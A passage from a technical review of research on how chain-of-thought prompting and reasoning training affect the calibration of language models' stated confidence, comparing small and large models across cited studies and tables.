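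There is better support for a weaker version of the theory, in which the first guess influences the reasoning but doesn't settle the outcome. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They measured how strongly each model favoured one option when prompted to answer directly, then examined the reasoning it wrote for the same question. Their detailed results are for Mistral on everyday-knowledge questions. When Mistral strongly favoured an option, it wrote shorter reasoning, stated a conclusion more explicitly and gave fewer reasons against the other options. Its reasoning also tended to support the option it had first favoured, even when that option was wrong.

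These are correlations, and a model would probably also write a short chain and keep its answer if it could answer correctly without reasoning. The confidently wrong cases are therefore more informative than the overall pattern. Wan and colleagues also expected reasoning to help more when the prompt supplied the necessary facts, because the model would rely less on its prior beliefs. On StrategyQA, which asks yes/no questions that need several facts, supplying those facts increased the benefit of reasoning from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama, but reduced it from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo.

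More direct evidence comes from experiments that force a model to continue from a bad start. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) used competition maths problems that a model solved only some of the time. The researchers kept the first 15% of a failed attempt and had the same model finish it 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the models started afresh, for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) found a drop of up to 27.5% in a similar test of a 14-billion-parameter model, and adding "wait" and "however" after the bad start did not help the models recover.

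Early text can therefore steer a chain of thought towards a wrong answer. But these experiments used reasoning-trained models and measured only accuracy, so they support the second stage of lock-in without testing the third.

### Does confidence follow the argument?

The third stage requires the model to become more confident as its argument accumulates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an apparent example, in which the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model, moves from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and the answer is wrong. A single example cannot show how common this is, and broader tests on ordinary models mostly fail to find it.

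Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested three instruction-tuned models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, along with several reasoning-trained models. They asked each model for an answer before and after the chain of thought, and recorded the probability of the final answer after each step. The instruction-tuned models changed their first answer in only 25% of cases, which is consistent with settling on an answer early. On most tasks, the probability of the final answer stayed nearly flat throughout the chain. The researchers chose mostly tasks on which reasoning adds little accuracy, so this may not hold for arithmetic.

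Stated confidence doesn't clearly grow with length either. In one of the models Cacioli tested, stated confidence tended to be lower when the reasoning was longer (rank correlation −0.41 over 409 answers), whereas lock-in predicts a positive correlation. Question difficulty could explain this, since harder questions lead to longer reasoning and deserve lower confidence, but the correlation was still −0.36 after Cacioli controlled for difficulty.

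In the closest test on a small model, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*) gave maths problems with images to Qwen3-VL 4B, an instruction-tuned vision-language model. They changed its reasoning in three ways before asking for its confidence.

First, they replaced the image description, the reasoning or the answer with a different one and compared the model's confidence distributions before and after. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones, and counted values up to 0.1 as essentially no change. By that standard, confidence did not change in about 40% of description swaps, 58% to 72% of answer swaps and 18% to 23% of reasoning swaps.

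They conclude that confidence is largely independent of the reasoning. That is too strong a claim about the reasoning itself, because about four in five swaps changed the distribution by more than their threshold. But the divergence measures only the size of a change, not its direction, so it can't show whether better arguments produced higher confidence.

Second, they hid a growing share of the chain from the model. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75%, then went back up when they hid everything. If the chain were acting as evidence for the answer, confidence should have been lowest with no chain. One weakness of this test is that Yang, Han and colleagues define the chain to include the final answer, so at 100% the model may have been rating an answer it could no longer see.

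Third, they looked for phrases in which the model expressed doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of its chains. They measured confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence that contained it. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases and showed no overall tendency to fall, so expressing doubt usually did little to lower this model's confidence in its answer.

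#### A proposed conflict between reasoning and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, propose that solving a problem interferes with judging it. They compared the internal activations of 7B and 8B models under two prompts. One asked only how confident the model was that it could answer a question, and the other asked for both an answer and its confidence in that answer.

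For each prompt, researchers identified two directions in the model's activations. One separates high from low stated confidence, and the other separates questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For the Qwen2.5 7B base model, the similarity peaked at +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and reached −0.63 when it also reasoned through the question. The researchers call this the "reasoning contamination effect".

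The name overstates what the experiment can show. Miao and Ungar took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the reversal comes from the request and not from any written reasoning. Most of the direct prompts in this literature also ask for an answer and a confidence together, so contamination would affect both direct and chain-of-thought prompts and could not by itself explain a difference between them.

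### Trust in the model's own answer

A model may also be more confident in an answer because the conversation presents it as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this on six open models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen3 4B and 30B, and Gemma 3 4B and 27B.

One experiment used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each paired with one option as the proposed answer. In one version, the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just said it, and the user then asked how confident the model was in "your answer". In the other, the user supplied both the question and the option, and asked about "the answer". Both versions used all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong.

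On all three measures, the models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The average increase was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The largest increase for a single model was 46.1 points, for Qwen3 30B. The abstract's figure of "up to 26%" higher confidence is the average over six models for the phrases.

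Because only one option can be right, a consistent model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total was about 135% to 243% when the options came from the user and 198% to 315% when they came from the assistant. The models were overconfident in both cases, but presenting an option as their own made them more so and raised ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average.

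This helps explain why stated confidence starts out so high, but it explains less about the effect of reasoning prompts. The researchers inserted the proposed answers as bare options without reasoning, so the models had not chosen them. The change in wording from "your answer" to "the answer" may also account for part of the difference. More importantly, a model gives its own answer under both direct and chain-of-thought prompts, so ownership can explain a difference between the prompts only if the model's own written reasoning further raises its confidence in that answer.

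The same design could test whether written reasoning strengthens the effect of ownership. Researchers could place a complete chain and its answer in either the user's turn or the assistant's turn, then do the same with the answer alone. If moving the text from the user's turn to the assistant's raised confidence more for the complete chain than for the answer alone, written reasoning would be strengthening the effect. If it raised confidence equally for both, ownership couldn't explain a difference in confidence between the two prompts.

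### Backtracking, hedging and straight lines

The first two theories hold that reasoning text pushes confidence up. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, argue that the effect depends on the kind of reasoning. Reasoning-trained models often write what the researchers call "slow thinking", in which they try alternatives, check results and go back. Instruction-tuned models more often proceed directly from question to answer.

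Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning-trained models with instruction-tuned counterparts built on the same four 32-billion-parameter families. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall, and the other four are maths and non-maths parts of two hard multiple-choice benchmarks. They used the same prompt to ask every model to reason step by step, assess its confidence and choose one of ten labelled classes, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Both groups therefore had a chain-of-thought prompt but differed in their training.

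They report that the reasoning-trained model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their full figures show 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro maths (0.105 against 0.094). The published results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with reasoning on are identical to three decimal places on all six datasets, so one set is probably a copy of the other. The reasoning-trained models still generally did better when both sets are excluded.

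Better accuracy does not explain that pattern. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5 had similar accuracy (72.7% and 71.8%), but R1-Distill-Qwen had a much lower ECE (0.042 versus 0.129). Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence classes, while R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely.

The advantage depends on how the models state their confidence. The table compares the labelled classes with a freely written number on NonambigQA, listing the instruction-tuned model first and its reasoning-trained counterpart second. For Qwen3, these are two modes of the same model.

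| Pair | ECE, classes | ECE, number | AUROC, classes | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.720 → 0.749 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.643 → 0.721 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.721 → 0.743 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off → on | 0.403 → 0.226 | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.572 → 0.757 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

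When models could give any number as their confidence instead of choosing a labelled class, ECE no longer improved in three of the four pairs, although AUROC improved in all four. GLM-Z1's ECE was higher than GLM-4's mostly because its accuracy was 8 points lower. Most studies of small models use numeric confidence ratings, so they may miss a benefit that appears with labelled classes.

#### Calibration as the chain unfolds

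To find out when the difference arises, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and had the model give its answer and confidence at each point. They used the two factual datasets because accuracy there changes little as the chain grows.

The reasoning-trained models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned. For the instruction-tuned models on NonambigQA, the Brier score was best before any reasoning and followed no consistent trend after that. Most of these models' trends on the two datasets were not statistically significant, and some of the significant ones showed calibration getting worse. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning can therefore fail to improve calibration in 32-billion-parameter models too, at least on factual questions.

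#### Taking the backtracking out

Yoon and colleagues next edited the chains of R1-Distill-Qwen 32B and prompted it again for an answer and a confidence. In one version, they cut the part about the model's own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 rewrote the chain so that it led directly to the final answer, without alternatives or backtracking.

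| Reasoning text | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No discussion of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Straight line | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
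| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

On TriviaQA, the straight-line chain nearly quadrupled ECE, leaving it slightly higher than with no chain. On NonambigQA, ECE was slightly lower with the straight-line chain than with none. AUROC was higher with the chain than without one on both datasets. Many small models showed a similar combination of ECE and AUROC results.

As before, adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of mean confidence. On TriviaQA, this estimate is 0.85 with no chain, 0.89 with the straight-line chain and 0.77 with the original chain. The straight-line chain raised confidence slightly more than it raised accuracy. The original chain had almost the same accuracy as the straight-line chain, but its doubts and detours lowered confidence by about 0.12 in comparison.

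Yoon and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to exploring alternatives and backtracking. When they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the reasoning without these behaviors, they also told it to remove hedges and be concise, so the edits do not isolate the behaviors' effect. Removing hedges alone accounts for roughly half of the rise in ECE on both datasets. The rest could come from the lost alternatives or the shorter text.

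In one example, the model is asked which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. It names Denmark, considers Sweden and Norway, and writes near the end that it is "fairly confident" but "not 100% sure". The straight-line version omits the other countries and that sentence. The original chain had therefore almost stated a confidence class in words, and the model may have just converted those words into a label. Removing the hedges moved almost all its TriviaQA ratings to 95% or 65%. Its answers were usually right at 95% and usually wrong at 65%, which explains why AUROC rose even though calibration got worse.

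Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait," to finished chains of thought to make the reasoning-trained models continue, but the extra text did not reliably improve calibration.

#### Showing ordinary models how to explore

In the experiment most directly relevant to prompting, Yoon and colleagues did not change the models' training. They gave three instruction-tuned 32B models three examples of exploratory reasoning, written by R1-Distill-Qwen, and asked them to reason in the same way. They compared the results with those from a two-turn prompt, in which the model answers first and then assesses its confidence. Their original one-turn prompt was often a stronger baseline, so the table includes it too.

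| Model | Questions | ECE, one turn | ECE, two turns | ECE, exploratory examples | AUROC, one turn | AUROC, two turns | AUROC, exploratory examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | TriviaQA | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | NonambigQA | 0.297 | 0.309 | 0.269 | 0.720 | 0.658 | 0.696 |
| GLM-4 32B | TriviaQA | 0.084 | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.675 | 0.631 | 0.796 |
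| GLM-4 32B | NonambigQA | 0.246 | 0.338 | 0.126 | 0.643 | 0.573 | 0.715 |
| EXAONE-3.5 32B | TriviaQA | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.749 | 0.712 | 0.798 |
| EXAONE-3.5 32B | NonambigQA | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.279 | 0.721 | 0.670 | 0.759 |

The examples lowered ECE in all six cases, even compared with the better of the two baselines. They also improved AUROC over the one-turn prompt in five of the six cases. The gains over that prompt were modest for Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5 but large for GLM-4, whose ECE on NonambigQA halved.

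This is good evidence that the form of reasoning affects calibration even without extra training. It is less clear which feature of the examples matters, because neither baseline had examples. Three straight-line examples would have been a useful control, since any examples might change how a model uses the confidence classes.

### Why small models might react differently

Lock-in can widen the gap between average confidence and accuracy more in small models than in large ones, even if it raises confidence in each wrong answer by the same amount, because small models tend to be wrong more often. Hiremath and Hiremath assume that confidence in right answers is already close to 1, so any growth in the gap comes from wrong answers. If reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers by 0.10 and corrects none of them, the gap grows by 0.05 in a model that is wrong half the time and by 0.02 in one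 that is wrong a fifth of the time.

Little evidence suggests that small models are also more prone to lock-in. A bad start reduced accuracy by about the same amount in the 7B, 14B and 32B models. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted flawed passages into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All of them recovered poorly, and in three model families the larger models were worse at recovering from a short passage about an unrelated question. Prompting them with "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably when the inserted reasoning contained errors, though not enough to match their performance from a fresh start. These models were all trained for reasoning, so susceptibility could still vary with size among instruction-tuned models.

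For ownership, the six models form three pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model. The table averages the extra confidence in "own" answers over these pairs and three confidence measures, using Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' published results for each model.

| Questions | Smaller models (4B to 8B) | Larger models (27B to 70B) | Comparisons in which the smaller model had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
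| MMLU, multiple choice | 21 points | 19 points | 6 of 9 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 18 points | 11 points | 6 of 9 |
| GSM8K | 20 points | 8 points | 7 of 9 |
| TruthfulQA | 11 points | 8 points | 6 of 9 |

The effect was larger in the smaller models on average, most clearly on GSM8K maths problems, but this pattern did not hold in every model family. On multiple-choice MMLU, stated confidence rose more in the larger Qwen3 model (35 percentage points at 30B, 20 at 4B) but more in the smaller Llama 3.1 model (8 points at 8B, 1.5 at 70B). If a chain of thought adds to ownership, it may affect small models more, but these experiments did not include chains of thought.

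The evidence on the form of reasoning comes almost entirely from 32B models. In an appendix, Yoon and colleagues compare reasoning-trained models with ordinary ones at several sizes on NonambigQA, and find that the relative improvement in Brier score grows with size. This suggests that small models gain less from exploratory reasoning. But the comparison uses only one dataset and differently trained models, so it does not show how a reasoning prompt would affect a small instruction-tuned model.

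Teaching small models to backtrack may help less if it changes their text more than their confidence ratings. In an example from R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, confidence dipped when the reasoning turned to another candidate and recovered when it rejected that candidate. In Qwen3-VL 4B, a vision model, confidence barely moved when the reasoning expressed doubt. But the two models also differ in training and task, so the contrast may not be due to size. A fair test would give equally long examples of exploratory and direct reasoning to instruction-tuned models from one family, ranging from about 3 to 32 billion parameters.

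## Do models trained to reason avoid the problem?

A reasoning-trained model writes a long chain of thought by default, so telling it to think step by step changes little. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial reasoning models with a plain request for an answer and a confidence level, a chain-of-thought prompt and two more elaborate prompts. On average, accuracy and calibration were about the same under all four prompts. To measure how reasoning training affects confidence, researchers have to compare different models under the same prompt.

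### One prompt, eight models

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison at three sizes. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, it compared an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with R1-Distill-Qwen, which learned by imitation from 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them long chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1. The third model at each of these sizes was R1-Distill-Qwen with added reinforcement learning, on coding problems at 14B and maths problems at 32B. At 671 billion parameters, the paper compared the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1.

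All eight models received a prompt that invited step-by-step reasoning and asked for a confidence from 0% to 100%. The table covers AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, and SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions.

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 6.0% | 0.625 | 0.622 |
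| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Imitation | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 5.7% | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| DeepCoder 14B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 5.3% | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruction | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Imitation | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
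| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

On AIME, reasoning training improved calibration at every model size. Imitation cut the 14B model's ECE from 0.760 to 0.342, and reinforcement learning cut it further to 0.222. Most of the improvement came from more correct answers. Accuracy rose from 11% to 47% and then 58%, while rough mean confidence, estimated as before by adding accuracy and ECE, fell only from 0.87 to 0.81 and then 0.80.

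Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves calibration beyond what imitation achieves. At 14B, it did so only by making the model right more often. On all four of their reasoning benchmarks (AIME, two sets of science questions and a set of logic puzzles), the sum of accuracy and ECE differed by no more than 0.01 between the imitation-trained model and DeepCoder, the model trained further with reinforcement learning. Skywork-OR1's ECE on AIME improved even though its accuracy was 14 points lower than that of the model it was built from, because its mean confidence fell from about 0.90 to 0.70.

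This may explain an apparent conflict with *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which reports that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards leaves models "excessively over-confident in incorrect answers". ECE can fall even when a model is more confident in each wrong answer, if it gives far fewer of them.

Zeng and colleagues also see a trade-off. Another ranking measure, the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong answers, often fell after imitation training, and they suggest that errors had become harder to spot. But an uninformative confidence score would equal the error rate on this measure, so the measure tends to fall as a model improves. For the 14B models on AIME, it fell from 0.941 to 0.856 while the error rate fell from 89% to 53%. Relative to that baseline, confidence had become a much better guide to errors, as the rise in AUROC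 also indicates.

### Hard facts divide the small models from the large one

On SimpleQA, the effect of reasoning training on ECE depended on model size. Imitation raised ECE from 0.625 to 0.719 at 14B and from 0.623 to 0.702 at 32B. Reinforcement learning barely changed it at 14B but brought it back to 0.624 at 32B. DeepSeek-V3 had an ECE of 0.515, compared with 0.324 for R1. AUROC changed by no more than 0.02 at any size, so the training changed the models' overall confidence but hardly changed how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

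This is the clearest difference between small and large models in the research so far, and it concerns the effect of training. All eight models were given a reasoning prompt, so the results cannot show how such a prompt affects a small instruction-tuned model. Some models may not have reasoned on the factual questions, because the prompt for those questions instructed them to reason step by step "if helpful".

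#### Questions the models declined

Models could decline to answer, and Zeng and colleagues calculated calibration only for the questions each model attempted, which complicates the comparison. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, a second set of factual questions, the instruction-tuned 14B model declined 1,136 questions, while the imitation-trained one declined only 102. At 32B, the instruction-tuned model declined 2,492 and the imitation-trained one 76. DeepSeek-V3 declined 480 and R1 declined 81.

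When an instruction-tuned model declines questions it would probably get wrong and a reasoning-trained model answers them, only the reasoning-trained model's ECE includes those questions. This could make reasoning training look harmful even if both models had the same confidence in every answer they both gave.

To check this, Zeng and colleagues also scored the models on only the questions that all models of a given size had attempted, pooled over the two benchmarks. The last column below gives mean confidence, estimated as before. The arrows run from instruction tuning to imitation to reinforcement learning, or from DeepSeek-V3 to R1.

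| Size | Accuracy | ECE | Approximate mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 12.5% → 10.5% → 10.0% | 0.598 → 0.692 → 0.684 | 0.72 → 0.80 → 0.78 |
| 32B | 17.4% → 17.5% → 17.1% | 0.591 → 0.640 → 0.600 | 0.77 → 0.82 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 27.5% → 34.6% | 0.496 → 0.317 | 0.77 → 0.66 |

The divergence persists here. With imitation training, the 14B model became about 7 points more confident and 2 points less accurate on the same questions. R1 was about 11 points less confident than V3 and 7 points more accurate. Accuracy therefore explains less than half of the difference, unlike on AIME.

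The declined questions also matter because ECE does not reward a model for saying "I don't know". When the imitation-trained 14B model answered questions that its instruction-tuned counterpart had declined, it was right 2.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.718. In the clinic, delivering one of those answers would carry an average penalty of 0.98, compared with 0.20 for passing the question to the nurse. The instruction-tuned model would have passed these questions on without a threshold.

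#### How firm is the divergence?

The result depends partly on when the model states its confidence. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with two other prompts. One asked for a probability from 0 to 1, and the other was a two-turn prompt in which the model answered and then assessed its answer. DeepCoder 14B had a higher ECE than the instruction-tuned 14B model in all six combinations of prompt and factual benchmark. R1 had a lower ECE than V3 in five of the six. The exception was SimpleQA with the two-turn prompt, where R1's ECE was 0.551 and V3's was 0.500.

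For that combination, ECE was higher in the final reasoning-trained model than in the instruction-tuned one, by 0.22 at 14B, 0.15 at 32B and 0.05 at DeepSeek scale. The increase still shrank with model size, but calibration didn't improve at any size. Whether reasoning training improves large models' calibration on facts therefore depends on how the researcher asks for their confidence.

The models also differ in training as well as size. The 14B and 32B models learned to imitate R1's text, while R1 developed its reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. A small model that imitates a more knowledgeable one could pick up its assured tone without knowing as many facts. Consistent with this, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that an 8B model trained on R1's chains used more decisive language than R1 on two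 sets of expert-level questions, although R1 was more accurate. Separating the effects of size and imitation would require training models of several sizes with the same reinforcement learning and without chains from another model.

### Why reasoning-trained models rarely decline

The usual reward encourages guessing. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only a correct answer earns a reward, declining to answer earns the same as being wrong, and a lucky guess earns as much as an answer based on knowledge. A model with even a 2% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward if it answers.

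In Zeng and colleagues' 14B and 32B models, the number of declined questions dropped after training to imitate R1, and reinforcement learning then changed it little (from 102 to 103 and from 76 to 63). This still fits the explanation, because R1 had itself been through reinforcement learning and rarely declined. The drop also occurred in two models trained from instruction-tuned versions, so it isn't just a result of skipping instruction tuning. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, declined 43 questions, while the instruction-tuned model had declined 2,492.

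Later work finds the same tendency on unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning training made models worse at declining such questions, although it made their answers more accurate. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some questions were grade-school maths problems with one necessary number removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to decline if so.

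The instruction-tuned models were better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, while the reasoning-trained models were better at answering than at declining. Part of that difference could come from better answers, since reasoning training raises accuracy on maths. But the reasoning-trained models also identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of the chain and then kept reasoning, so the problem in these cases was more a failure to act on the gap than a failure to notice it.

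### Small reasoning-trained models in 2026

Newer small models are still badly overconfident on hard factual questions. Xi and colleagues measured the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning on four benchmarks, with 1,000 questions each and ten responses per question. Qwen3's ECE ranged from 0.178 on TriviaQA, where 73% of its answers were right, to 0.661 on a checked version of SimpleQA, where 7% were right. On the three benchmarks other than SimpleQA, Ministral's ECE was higher than Qwen3's, ranging from 0.247 on TriviaQA to 0.627 on EntityQuestions, which asks for simple facts about people, places and works.

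Qwen3's confidence fell on harder questions, but far too little. Its average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, fell 18 points, from about 0.91 on TriviaQA to 0.73 on SimpleQA, while its accuracy fell 66 points. These estimates are rough because 2% to 28% of Qwen3's responses, depending on the benchmark, had no readable confidence.

Qwen3's confidence ranking was more encouraging, with an AUROC of 0.81 on EntityQuestions and 0.71 on NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Shen's instruction-tuned models had a median AUROC of 0.53, but they were tested on multiple-choice questions. Ministral scored lower than Qwen3, with 0.73 on EntityQuestions, 0.64 on NQ-open and only 0.53 on SimpleQA. Xi and colleagues did not test instruction-tuned counterparts of these models, so their results don't show what the reasoning training changed.

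*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models on TriviaQA and two other sets of short questions, and found only minor differences on average. The paper suggests this is because such questions need little reasoning. But SimpleQA needs little reasoning too, and Zeng and colleagues found harm there at 14B, so the harm may occur only when questions are so hard that the model rarely knows the answer.

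#### Hesitant wording, confident tokens

Gani and colleagues studied how small models word their reasoning. They compared the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained on R1's maths and science reasoning chains. Another language model rated how decisive the text was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared this rating with confidence measures based on the small model's computations, such as its token probabilities.

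On graduate-level questions, the rating fell from 0.96 to 0.58 for Qwen and from 0.80 to 0.46 for Llama. Token-based confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.82 for Qwen and rose from 0.74 to 0.79 for Llama. The trained models questioned and corrected themselves much more in their writing, but their token-based confidence stayed high. Gani and colleagues therefore call the new caution unfaithful to the model's internal state.

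This comparison did not include accuracy, so it cannot show whether the wording misleads a reader. Zeng and colleagues' 14B models answered only 29% to 41% of questions from the same benchmark correctly. If the 7B and 8B models did no better, the hesitant wording matched their accuracy more closely than either the decisive wording or the token probabilities did.

Token probabilities can even be higher for wrong outputs than for correct ones. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested whether uncertain tokens reveal errors in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B. In thinking mode, the AUROC was 0.308, so chains with errors tended to look more certain than chains without them. Althoubi found a similar reversal in the 8B model's answers with reasoning on. However, the 4B model's accuracy on unaltered problems fell from 29.1% to 12.8% in thinking mode, so its result may not be typical of a model that reasons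 well.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Some reasoning-trained models let users choose how long they reason. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of length from the effect of training, but three 2025 studies that varied length reached conflicting conclusions.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 statements from UN climate panel reports. The panel's scientists had labelled their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, and the model had to guess the label. As its thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. In a similar test on whether substances cause cancer, its overconfidence grew from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

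"Overconfidence" here means that the model chose higher labels than the experts did. If the experts' label is "medium" and the model guesses "high", the study counts the guess as overconfident, even if the model is suitably unsure of it and would give it only a 40% chance of being right. The result therefore shows that thinking raised the model's ratings of the science, but not whether its confidence in its own answers became less reliable.

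Thinking also did little to improve the guesses. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Access to a search engine raised accuracy to 88.3%. The model may have found the labels themselves, which are printed in the published reports, but either way it needed information it could not get by thinking longer.

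#### Questions that the model always gets wrong

Mei and colleagues measured how confident OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were in their own answers at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They write in their abstract that the models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but averaged over the five benchmarks, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

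The claim about overconfidence is based partly on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these questions, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high effort. Accuracy on this subset is always zero, so ECE equals the mean confidence, and any increase in that mean counts as worse calibration.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would fail this test. At low effort, such a model might answer 100 questions with a confidence of 0.7 in each and get 70 right. At high effort, it might get the same 70 and ten more right, with a confidence of 0.8. Its ECE is 0 both times, but on the 20 questions it got wrong at both levels, its ECE rises from 0.7 to 0.8. That rise shows that the model became more confident in persistent mistakes, which matters to anyone who relies on those answers, but not that calibration got worse overall, because that also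 depends on the questions the model gets right.

#### Forcing a model to keep thinking

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found a clear benefit from reasoning. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen 32B on 270 questions, about half of them maths and most of the rest factual. They cut the chain off at a set length, and if the model tried to stop earlier, they added "Wait," to make it continue.

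| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | None | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | About 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Maths | None | 27% | 0.59 |
| Maths | About 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

Across all the questions, AUROC rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.80 within 500 tokens. On the factual questions, confidence became much more informative with almost no change in accuracy. Podolak and Verma suggest that the model has to write down alternative answers before it can tell how unsure it is. In support of this, they showed the chains to GPT-4o-mini and had it predict the model's final answer. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty about its prediction identified wrong answers almost as well as the model's own stated confidence did (AUROC 0.84 and 0.85 with the longest chains). The chain therefore contains most of the signal in the model's confidence, though the model could also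 have another source for it.

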